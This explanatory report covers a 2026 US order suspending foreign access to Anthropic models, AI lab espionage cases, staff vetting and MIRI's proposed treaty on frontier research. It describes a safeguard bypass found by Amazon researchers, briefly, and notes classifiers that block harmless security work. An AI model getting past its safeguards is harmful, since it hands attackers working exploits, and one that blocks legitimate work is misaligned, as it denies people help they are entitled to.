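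The order also shut out foreign employees who were working on the models. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that such a control could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The number of people affected is unknown. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, but many of them were already citizens or permanent residents, or have since become so. The Information, a technology news site, reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign staff at American laboratories from the most advanced models, but dropped the idea after companies objected.

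### What Amazon's researchers found

The government acted after it learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. The researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

David Sacks, who had been President Trump's AI czar, called this a grave danger and said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. By his account, which Rozenshtein quotes, the administration imposed the export control as a last resort after Anthropic refused its request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model.

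Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the flaw was narrow. It said the method unlocked one kind of request and revealed minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Before the release, American and British government testers, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. None had found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. Anthropic added that officials had given it only verbal evidence, and that applying the same standard to every leading AI company would halt nearly all their releases.

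It later gave the same tasks to other models. Three less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the exploit code, even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models. If these results are right, a foreign hacker could still get almost all of the withheld capabilities elsewhere, including from a Chinese company that Lutnick could not regulate.

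This is the right comparison, but Anthropic ran it on its own product, weeks after filing for a stock-market listing. The comparison also covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Officials might reasonably have feared that someone could extend the method to more dangerous tasks, and Anthropic expects somebody to find a universal bypass eventually. The government has published no evidence either way. Political hostility may also have contributed to the order, since Anthropic was already suing the administration over a Pentagon blacklisting, and the Secretary of Defense publicly celebrated the order.

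The repair was small. Fable 5 relies partly on classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. Anthropic trained a new one that it says stops the reported method in more than 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model. The new classifier also blocks more of ordinary users' harmless programming work. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused to act before the letter, the order achieved what persuasion had not, but a few days' notice with the same threat might have achieved it too.

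Part of the difficulty was that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, are now drafting a scale. They propose scoring a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could discover it. Anthropic says Amazon's method would score very low on the first two. Officials could use such a scale to decide whether a company should repair a model or withdraw it, but they would need to do the scoring themselves or have someone independent do it.

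### Having the weights, using the model and building it

Lutnick's letter imposed the same licence requirement on three activities that carry very different risks. Anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards and give others copies that the developer cannot get back.

A remote user receives a model's answers but not its weights. Anthropic can refuse her requests or close her account, and it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. In June, the government ended foreign use within hours, which would have been impossible if the weights had been in circulation.

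An engineer who helps build the model can take what she learned to another employer, even after Anthropic closes her account. The deemed-export rule already covers part of that knowledge.

A control on the model weights alone would have applied to foreign staff with direct access to them. It would not have affected the public, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when people use the models online. The order instead banned all access by foreigners, so a paralegal in Toronto who wanted help with a contract was subject to the same rule as an engineer from a rival laboratory.

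Remote users can still acquire some of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this with its models. But distillation takes a very large number of questions, so a company can look for it in request patterns. Limits on bulk use would address distillation more directly than a ban on every foreigner, and would also restrict an American front company working for a foreign laboratory.

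### Is an answer from a model an export?

For years the Commerce Department had told companies that remote access to software is not an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions to this effect, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export law. The bill would have been unnecessary if the department already had the power to control remote access.

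*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, examines the rule for foreigners inside the United States. The rule applies only when someone releases technology or source code to them, and the bureau explained in 2016 that the mere possibility of access does not count as a release. A Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, source code or design.

The department could answer that distillation lets users extract the technology indirectly. The essay compares this to recovering source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled engineer can sometimes do that, yet the regulations expressly say that showing object code to a foreigner inside the country is not a deemed export. Distillation is similarly laborious and incomplete, so it is hard to see why the law should treat it differently.

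Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that some of a model's answers count as technology, which the regulations define as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If Mythos 5 gave a foreign user instructions for using controlled hacking software, that answer might be an export even though the model stayed in California. This is the government's best argument, but it supports controlling only dangerous answers. To justify banning all use, officials would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not keep such answers from foreigners, which was the point in dispute.

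Ordinary remote use was probably not an export under the existing rules. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, asked a federal court in Washington to decide the question on 23 June because the order had cut off its developers in Canada (CNA, *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*). Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the order (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*), so the court never ruled. An 18-day shutdown can seriously harm a business and still end before a judge rules on it.

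### Trusted access

Mythos 5 was already under a narrower restriction called trusted access. A developer gives a model's most dangerous abilities only to users it has checked and approved, and everyone else gets a version with stronger safeguards. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Anthropic's trusted access programme, Project Glasswing, use Mythos models to find flaws in software before attackers do. InfoQ (2026) reports that the model had found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them of high or critical severity.

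Anthropic chose the first partners itself, but since June the government has also had a say in who gets access. Only American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Anthropic had to coordinate with officials before restoring access for the others. On the same day a second AI developer, which Mayer Brown does not name, released new models to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request and told officials who the partners were. The developer called this a short-term step before a wider release.

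The check applies to organisations and their purposes more than to individuals. Under the exemption of 26 June, an approved American power company could let its Indian engineers use Mythos 5, while a British power company could not give it to anyone. This is more sensible than sorting users by passport, because the approved company can supervise its staff and has an obvious defensive use for the model. But a company's approval reveals little about any one employee, so the company still has to watch for people like Khan who misuse legitimate access.

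Small organisations are likely to lose out. A hospital with one security specialist may need help with old software more than Microsoft does, but it has fewer contacts at an AI laboratory and less to offer as a partner. Its specialist can use Fable 5, but that model's classifiers deliberately block many harmless security requests because they resemble dangerous ones. Anthropic's account of the June events does not give the criteria for joining Glasswing or a way to appeal a refusal, whereas the legal grounds for barring a microbiologist from working with anthrax are public.

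The trusted access programme continued in September, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public but limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Trusted access works only while the developer keeps the weights secure and no company releases an equally capable open-weight model.

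### Allies who depend on American models

The first letter made no exception for allies. British officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, yet British users lost the model along with everyone else. Businesses that had built it into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks. The French president warned that European governments could not rely on models that someone might switch off overnight.

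Woodward and Rogoyski see the order as proof of a dependence that had until then been theoretical. They argue that cyber defenders will need advanced models because attackers are beginning to use them to find and exploit weaknesses cheaply. Only companies in the United States and China produce the best models, and either government can cut off foreign users without warning. A country without its own leading developer could face attackers who have better tools than its defenders.

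They compare this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, even though most of its governments were American allies, because no promise of access was fully credible. Allies might want their own AI models for the same reason, but copying Galileo would be harder in AI. A navigation satellite works for years after launch, while a country that trained a leading model would have to spend much more on the next one to keep up.

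Woodward and Rogoyski therefore doubt that most countries can become self-sufficient. They recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access, run models on their own computers where possible, share the cost of development with neighbours and keep open-weight models as a reserve. In July 2026, British and American government testers had Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The American models ran without their usual safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have found the gap smaller.

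A defender who lost access to American models could therefore fall back on useful but clearly worse ones. She could keep any weights she had already downloaded, but China's October draft might stop her from getting the next version.

Théodore Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the motive, since Americans lost the models too and the government soon restored them. But an ally's defenders lose the same tools whatever the motive. The episode shows what Washington can do, but it is harder to establish how much 18 days without Fable 5 weakened anyone's defences. Anthropic's older models and its competitors' products still worked, and Woodward and Rogoyski themselves say that most successful intrusions exploit basic security failings.

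### No general rule on models

The order has not led to a general rule on who may use advanced models. The decision of 30 June applied only to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so officials could send a similar letter about any later model. An executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary process for companies to work with the government before releasing a model. Anthropic has since promised officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for testing. These are one company's commitments, and its competitors cannot learn from them which features of a model would lead to a ban.

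Commerce issued a general rule on remote access in November 2026, but it concerns chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop foreign customers from avoiding chip controls by renting computing power in third countries. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule also repealed the 2025 control on model weights.

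WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Remote Access Security Act has not become law. The department has therefore twice claimed power over remote access without waiting for Congress. But the November rule is much easier to comply with than the June letter, because it sets a numerical threshold and sorts customers by where their company is headquartered, which a data centre can usually find out without checking anyone's citizenship.

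Mayer Brown suggests the bureau could do something similar for models by identifying the technical features that concern it and publishing a temporary listing. A company could then test for those features before release and apply for a licence in advance. The bureau would have to update the list often, because a model that seems uniquely dangerous may have several equals six months later.

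## Espionage and staff vetting at AI laboratories

The June 2026 order shut out Anthropic's foreign staff because of their nationality, although the government had not accused any of them of wrongdoing. American prosecutors have also brought cases against two engineers. Linwei Ding stole trade secrets from Google, and Abdulrahman Alfozan is accused of secretly recording meetings at OpenAI. Both were foreign citizens with permanent residence, so export law treated them as US persons and their employers needed no licence to show them controlled technology.

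### What the jury and the judge decided about Ding

Ding, a Chinese citizen, moved to the United States in 2010 and joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents to a personal account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential*. The documents described Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. They were not enough to run a Google model, but a reader could have learned a good deal from them about building the computer that trains one.

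Around June 2022 Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up. By early 2023 he was setting up his own, Zhisuan, and he later told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Prosecutors said he didn't tell Google about either company. They also said that while he was promoting Zhisuan in China, an intern used his Google badge to make him appear to be in the office, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*.

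In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted former Google engineer Linwei Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit. On 20 August the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge's finding that nothing at trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government. Ding had applied to a state talent programme in Shanghai and promised to help China catch up in computing power. But he applied in late 2023, and the judge considered what Ding knew or intended while he was copying the files.

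The theft convictions stand. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison, more than the standard range of zero to six months, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has sanctioned his business network (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). The courts have therefore established that an insider stole from his employer to start a business in China, but not that he spied for the Chinese state.

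### The recorder behind the television

Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who studied at MIT, joined OpenAI as an engineer in July 2025. The criminal complaint against him, summarised in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), alleges that he hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI staff found it on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with the government, and Alfozan had no authority to attend those discussions. He has pleaded not guilty and has not yet stood trial.

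No camera filmed anyone installing the device. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and prosecutors say it showed Alfozan looking behind the television. The same day, 5 October, security staff found a second, similar recorder and his identification in an unattended bag, The Tribune reports. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, three days before he was due to fly to Riyadh on a one-way ticket. His lawyer says he had an interview for American citizenship on 6 November.

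OpenAI called the recorder sophisticated, although its main component cost $24 on Amazon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI*. The company said it had no sign that the man accused of planting the recorder had taken model weights, source code or customer data. But controls on files do not stop a microphone from recording a discussion of which experiments worked.

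Prosecutors quoted in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* said investigators later found hundreds of audio files on his computer, including dozens of conversations recorded at OpenAI throughout September. OpenAI believes the device behind the television had been there only since about 28 September. If the prosecutors are right, recording at OpenAI went on for weeks before anyone noticed.

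Nobody has established that the Saudi government, or any other, was involved. Prosecutors say that a member of the Saudi royal family tried several times to recruit Alfozan for an AI project, and that a Saudi military official paid for the tickets Alfozan's wife and baby used to leave the country. Even if true, neither claim shows that anyone asked him to record meetings. In an October filing, prosecutors left open whether he wanted to enrich himself, help a foreign government or both (The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*).

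In November they told the court they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. On 24 November Judge Alex Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now". At the same hearing a prosecutor said investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. So far he is charged only with intercepting oral communications, which carries a maximum of five years in prison, but further charges are possible. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence wants a delay.

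### Three employees and one control plan

A laboratory that wants to keep foreign staff while protecting its secrets can write a technology control plan. The Commerce Department looks for six elements in such a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training, and self-evaluation. Khawam and Schnabel, who also worked on the biosecurity exemptions described earlier, argue in Just Security that every leading laboratory should have one if its foreign staff might gain access to controlled information.

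An aerospace company can log who opened which drawing. An AI laboratory should also log its staff's prompts to internal models and the models' outputs, because a model can produce controlled information that nobody has ever stored in a file.

Khawam and Schnabel propose vetting people more strictly the more damage they could do with their access. Three hypothetical employees illustrate how this would work.

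Suppose an AI laboratory hires a Brazilian web developer on a work visa to maintain its public site. The laboratory confirms her immigration status, checks her name against government watch lists and lets her start. But under a scheme that requires a closer review of anyone who uses unreleased models, she would need that review too if all the laboratory's programmers write code with its newest internal model. The laboratory could avoid this by giving her the public version. A laboratory that didn't separate its models in this way would have to closely vet nearly everyone.

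The second employee is a Chinese chemist, also on a visa, who tests whether an unreleased model will explain how to make a nerve agent. The laboratory reviews what the arms-export rules call "substantive contacts", such as regular travel to a country of concern, business or financial ties there, and continuing contact with its agents or citizens. She phones her parents in Chengdu every Sunday. Read literally, the rules count these calls as continuing contact with Chinese citizens, so the reviewer must judge whether they make her likely to pass on secrets. The same question would arise for nearly every immigrant from China, and a timid reviewer could end up judging people by their nationality instead of their conduct.

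Even if the chemist passes, the laboratory may need a licence from the Commerce Department before she can see the model's answers. The State Department's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese citizens to see answers that count as military technical data, and nobody can be sure beforehand which kind of answer the model will give. The laboratory would probably move her to other work and lose her expertise in the tests that need it most.

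The third is an American engineer from Ohio who can copy the weights of the company's best model. She needs no export licence, but she gets the strictest scrutiny of the three. The laboratory borrows the government's criteria for security clearances, which include foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. She fills in a detailed questionnaire, and the checks continue for as long as she has access, so a large gambling debt in her third year would count against her.

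This scheme probably would not have stopped Ding. He began copying files about three years after Google hired him, and slightly before his first known talks with a Chinese company, so even a perfect check at hiring would have found nothing. Ongoing checks might have found his start-up, although he was hiding it. An alarm on large uploads to personal accounts would have been a more direct defence.

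A review of Alfozan's contacts could easily have found that he was listed as a partner at a venture capital firm in Riyadh. He had also said on a podcast that he hoped eventually to return to Saudi Arabia. Neither fact is evidence of a crime, and many honest engineers abroad could say the same. His alleged target was conversations in a room he had no right to use, which a plan focused on files and models might overlook.

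### Help from Washington and a disclosure law in California

An employer can check court records and call former managers, but it cannot search intelligence files. In June 2026, a week before the order against Anthropic, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models. This help could include "assisting with personnel vetting", but the offer does not in itself give anyone a security clearance.

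Government help could also get round a difficulty with California law, which applies to most of the leading American laboratories because they are headquartered there. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer who hires an outside firm to investigate someone must tell her in writing what the inquiry will cover, get her written consent and let her request a copy of the report.

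Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. A candidate who is working for a foreign service could learn from the report what investigators know about her. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the government keep the sensitive information and send the laboratory only a recommendation. They would also let Congress override the state's procedures for a defined set of sensitive jobs.

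The law protects people from mistakes, however. Suppose an agency confuses a candidate with someone of the same name who once worked for a Chinese military institute. With a copy of the report, she could correct the error in a day. If the agency tells the laboratory only "no", she loses the job and may never find out why. Any exemption should therefore let candidates appeal to an official who can read the whole file, even if they cannot.

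### What the laboratories say they do now

AI companies have been hiring from the intelligence services. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, installed turnstiles and "tented spaces", and separated its private meeting rooms from its public ones. Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Anthropic has hired former intelligence staff to watch for risks among its employees, and says it uses strict vetting, access controls and monitoring. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to enter the building that houses its Superintelligence Lab. These details come from a Financial Times investigation, which Constantin (2026) summarises in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

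Before its stock-market listing in November, Anthropic told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that states and competitors might put pressure on employees after they join. This is the company's own account, but it is more credible than a press release because false statements to investors carry legal penalties. Neither Anthropic nor the other companies have published how many applicants they reject on security grounds, or how many of those rejected later prove innocent.

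Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until September 2026, claims that Chinese spies are already inside both companies. Asked on a podcast how sure he was, he said "90%". NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* gives no name, incident or document to support the claim. It could still be true, because a competent spy leaves little for colleagues to see, but that also makes it hard for a former researcher to know.

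Coxon is a more reliable source on how the companies vetted him and his colleagues. He describes the vetting as minimal and wants mandatory background checks and perhaps hiring rules like those of the aerospace industry. Anthropic describes its vetting as strict, which is hard to reconcile with his account, and outsiders cannot verify either description.

### Ten spies among ten thousand employees

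*The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a 2003 National Research Council report, calculated what would happen if an agency used polygraphs to screen 10,000 employees, ten of whom were spies. A polygraph records breathing, pulse and sweating while a person answers questions, and the examiner decides how strong a reaction counts as failure. The council assumed a more accurate test than it thought likely in real screening. The table shows the results for two failure thresholds.

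| | Pass mark set to catch most spies | Pass mark set to protect the innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Innocent employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Innocent employees who pass | 8,392 | 9,951 |
| Innocent employees for each spy among those who fail | about 200 | about 20 |

With the first pass mark, the test catches 80 per cent of the spies and wrongly fails 16 per cent of everyone else. Among 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, 8 spies and 1,598 innocent people would fail, so an employee who fails has only a 0.5 per cent chance of being a spy. The second pass mark wrongly fails far fewer people, but it clears eight of the ten spies, and their managers may then trust them more than before.

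The same arithmetic applies to interviews, questionnaires and software that looks for odd behaviour. A laboratory can do better by combining checks. Suppose everyone who fails the first test takes a second one of equal accuracy, and those who fail again take a third. On average, about 41 innocent employees and five of the ten spies would fail all three. But this works only if the checks make unrelated mistakes. An anxious person, for example, may fail every interview, while a trained spy with a well-prepared life story may pass them all.

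Graded vetting also makes false alarms manageable. If 50 people can move the weights and one of them is a spy, the stricter test wrongly fails about eight of the other 49. Investigators can look closely at eight people, but not at 1,598, and the company can meanwhile require a second person to approve any copying of the weights.

The council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. It accepted that a test can still deter some people or lead them to confess. Screening at AI laboratories may have similar benefits, but nobody can measure how many spies it deters from applying.

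### The record of the China Initiative

The Justice Department began its China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade-secret theft for China. Its successes included the 2021 jury conviction of Yanjun Xu, a Chinese intelligence officer, for plotting to steal aircraft-engine technology. But prosecutors also charged many university scientists with failing to disclose Chinese jobs or grants, often without alleging that they had passed on any secrets.

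Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, was one of them. Prosecutors said he had hidden his ties to a Beijing university while working on research for NASA. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and in September 2021 the judge acquitted him on every charge without a second trial (LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021)). The university had already dismissed him but later reinstated him.

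The department never published a full list of the cases. *MIT Technology Review* compiled one in December 2021 and counted 77. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and courts had convicted only about a quarter of those charged. Some defendants were awaiting trial and others were in China, beyond the reach of American courts, so the low figure is not entirely the result of weak cases. The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the official in charge, said he had found no racial bias in the department's decisions, but that grouping the cases under the initiative's name had created a harmful perception of the department.

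Yu Xie and colleagues measured some of the damage in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023). They surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent on the faculties of American universities between December 2021 and March 2022, as the initiative was ending. Seventy-two per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. Yet 89 per cent said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

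Frightened scientists may have been more willing to answer such a survey, and many people who think about leaving never do. Most of the researchers of Chinese origin whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed from 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025. But a scientist who stays and no longer applies for grants is also a loss. The survey covered university faculty, who depend on public money and must fill in the disclosure forms that come with it. The percentages may therefore not apply to well-paid engineers at OpenAI, though seeing a colleague's career ruined could frighten them too.

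### Should laboratories bar some nationalities outright?

A ban has some advantages. If screening misses most spies, a laboratory may be safer keeping out everyone whom a hostile government can easily pressure. An engineer with parents in China may be loyal when she passes her vetting and receive a threat against them a year later. The damage could also be permanent, because weights that one person has copied cannot be taken back. There are also precedents. The anthrax rules already exclude citizens of states that sponsor terrorism unless they have permanent residence, and Coxon points out that SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, already works under hiring restrictions because it is a defence contractor.

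Few people have publicly called for a complete ban on foreign staff at AI laboratories. Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, calls foreign staff with access to sensitive information a national security threat. She rightly observes that a rival can learn a lot from a company's plans and partners without stealing a model. But her complaint, as Mint reports it, is about weak federal oversight.

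A ban would also exclude many innocent people. If one employee in a hundred from the barred country were a spy, ten times the rate in the council's example, the laboratory would dismiss 99 innocent people for each spy, without giving any of them a chance to show they were harmless. Rival laboratories would want the most experienced of them, and China gained Qian Xuesen after the United States stopped trusting him. The American AI workforce depends heavily on people born abroad, so a ban would do great harm even if most of those dismissed stayed in the country.

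Deciding whom to bar is also hard. Aerospace rules generally treat permanent residents like citizens, so an AI laboratory that adopted those rules could still have hired both Ding and Alfozan. A ban on all Chinese citizens would have excluded Ding but not Alfozan. Few lists of hostile countries would include Saudi Arabia, whose state-backed AI company Humain invested $3 billion in Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI. Foreign governments can also recruit American citizens, such as Ahmad Abouammo, whom a jury convicted in 2022 of spying on Twitter users for Saudi officials.

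Khawam and Schnabel would let a person's contacts and conduct decide most cases. That rule is better than a ban for nearly all jobs, provided reviewers do not treat family phone calls as misconduct. The case for a ban is strongest for posts whose holders can move the weights of the best models, because there are few such posts and a mistake could be irreversible. Even for those posts, requiring at least two people to copy the weights would also protect against a disloyal American, and the company would not have to turn anyone away.

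## Proposals to prohibit and monitor frontier AI research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants governments to stop much of the secret research that AI laboratories entrust to vetted staff, however trustworthy those staff are. Its 2025 draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think such a system could kill everyone and that learning to build one safely may take decades. In the meantime, people could keep using existing models.

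### Why chip limits would weaken

The draft would forbid training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a third of what DeepSeek-V3 took. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ calculations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take two years to perform 10²⁴ calculations, so someone with a private cluster under the limit would struggle to train a forbidden model.

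Better training methods would undermine these limits. The number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. After three more years at that rate, the 16 chips would need four weeks to train a model as capable as one that would take them two years today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary calculations by a factor of about seven.

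If training methods kept improving, home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think doing so would be wrong, so they propose restricting research as well as chips. Readers can accept this reasoning without sharing their fear of extinction, because any fixed limit on computing power loses its effect as methods improve.

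### Controlled and banned research

The draft treaty would restrict four kinds of research:

- methods that make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train;
- ways of training a model on scattered chips that inspectors do not monitor;
- better manufacturing of AI chips;
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

Work on a particular use, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain free if it did not advance general abilities.

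A technical body would divide the restricted research into controlled research, which scientists could continue under monitoring, and banned research, which nobody could carry out, fund, supervise, publish or teach. The ban would be stricter than the encryption rules Peter Junger challenged in the 1990s, which let him teach his program to American students.

The draft does not assign particular topics to the two classes. The technical body's director could move the boundary between them immediately if waiting would endanger security. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's Executive Council approved it. The council's initial members, the United States and China, would each have a veto.

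### How inspectors would find violations

Scher's 2026 paper on verification considers three kinds of violator. The first is a secret state project with hidden data centres. The second is an established company such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, which has strong AI expertise and generally obeys the law. The third is a rogue academic or small group, perhaps acting out of conviction, who would make slow progress unless they found a new approach to AI. Inspectors could visit the company, but they would have to find the secret project or the rogue researchers first.

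Scher lists 28 mechanisms, including a few that prevent violations rather than detect them.

| Target | Number | Example | What inspectors would learn | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Protected whistleblowing | That a hidden project exists | Rewards for informants under American securities law |
| Declared organisations | 12 | Resident auditors | What researchers do each day | Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since 1978 |
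| Monitored chips | 5 | Analysis of chip activity | Whether a job looks like a banned experiment | Cloud companies' checks for unauthorised cryptocurrency mining |
| Spread of methods and models | 3 | Secrecy for training methods | Nothing directly, but fewer people could start a secret project | The Atomic Energy Act's Restricted Data |

Whistleblowing works only if informants can tell inspectors about a project without the government running it finding out who they are. The draft treaty would forbid retaliation, cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent reporting, and offer asylum to informants and their families. But an engineer who needs official permission to leave China could not easily accept asylum. Scher would also pay informants, as the American securities regulator does when it gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects.

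*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) points out that a state might also block or alter an informant's messages. Inspectors could instead meet every employee privately for the same length of time, so that nobody stood out. This would be impractical at a company as large as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees. An employee may also know too little to recognise a violation, so inspectors could show her what her employer had declared and ask whether it matched what she had seen.

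In ordinary interviews, inspectors would ask researchers what they had worked on since the ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors interview staff at chemical plants. Scher suggests that the researcher's own government might oversee the conversation to prevent misconduct. However, that government would then hear any report of a secret state project, so these interviews suit company staff better than potential informants. Scher also proposes funding research into better lie detection, since polygraphs are unreliable.

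Resident auditors would learn a company's trade secrets along with its research plans. Under the MIRI draft, they would come from the United States and China, so a French company would have to admit auditors from the two countries where its strongest competitors are based. Another version, *Article IX*, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would use staff from an international agency instead. Companies could also let an AI system read their code and report only possible violations to the auditors. The auditors would have to make sure that the system received all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

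Under prepublication review, officials would see a controlled result before other scientists did and could stop its release. Scher cites as precedents the Atomic Energy Act and the 1951 law used to issue George Davida's secrecy order. Review could prevent an honest scientist from publishing something dangerous by mistake, but people running a secret project would not submit their results.

Scher thinks governments could easily start using whistleblowing, interviews, ordinary intelligence gathering and signed statements from employees. Mechanisms for monitoring chips need much more research. Nobody can yet reliably verify which data trained a model or prove that a model is incapable of AI research. The closest precedent for chips that run only approved models is copy protection for software and digital media, which has a poor record. Some of the legal precedents are also weak. For example,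 the Chemical Weapons Convention lets member countries demand an inspection of any site at short notice, but none has ever done so.

### Eight chips, and one to ten per cent of the effort

Barnett (2025), Scher's colleague at MIRI, estimated in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* that about half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed fewer than eight H100s. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in the models' main training stage, found the paper that introduced each one, and estimated how many calculations its experiments took and how powerful the hardware was.

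These figures leave out failed experiments, much of the later testing at larger scale, and innovations that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep secret. The computing capacity used to develop a typical innovation was roughly doubling each year. If that continued, it would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. Future discoveries may therefore be harder to hide than past ones, although researchers short of chips would probably learn to use fewer.

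The draft treaty would let anyone own up to 16 H100s without monitoring, so a group with eight would be well under the limit. Inspectors who watched only large data centres would miss many discoveries, so they would depend on informants, interviews and intelligence agencies. They would have a better chance of finding a new method later, when a group wanted to test or use it on a large cluster, because the group would have to show them the training code and they could check it for anything new.

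Scher also guesses that a ban would reduce the total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. He reasons that most people and companies obey the law and that investors would withdraw their money. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on whether people believe governments will enforce the ban.

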